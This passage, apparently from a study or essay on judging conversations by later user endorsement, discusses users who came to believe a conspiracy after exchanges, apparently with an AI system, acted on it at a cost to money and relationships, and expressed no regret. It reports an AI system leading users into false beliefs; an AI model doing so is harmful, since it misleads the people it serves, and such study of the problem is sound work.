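Asking the same people again after a month, with the conversation in front of them, would be a much better test of what they endorse. It would probably work well for the messages, where people recognized the mistake as soon as they saw its effects. It would work less well for the false beliefs. Most users who had come to believe in a conspiracy and seemed to have acted on it expressed no regret, even when they had lost money or ended relationships. Like the converted Bob, they might look back on the exchange and approve of it.
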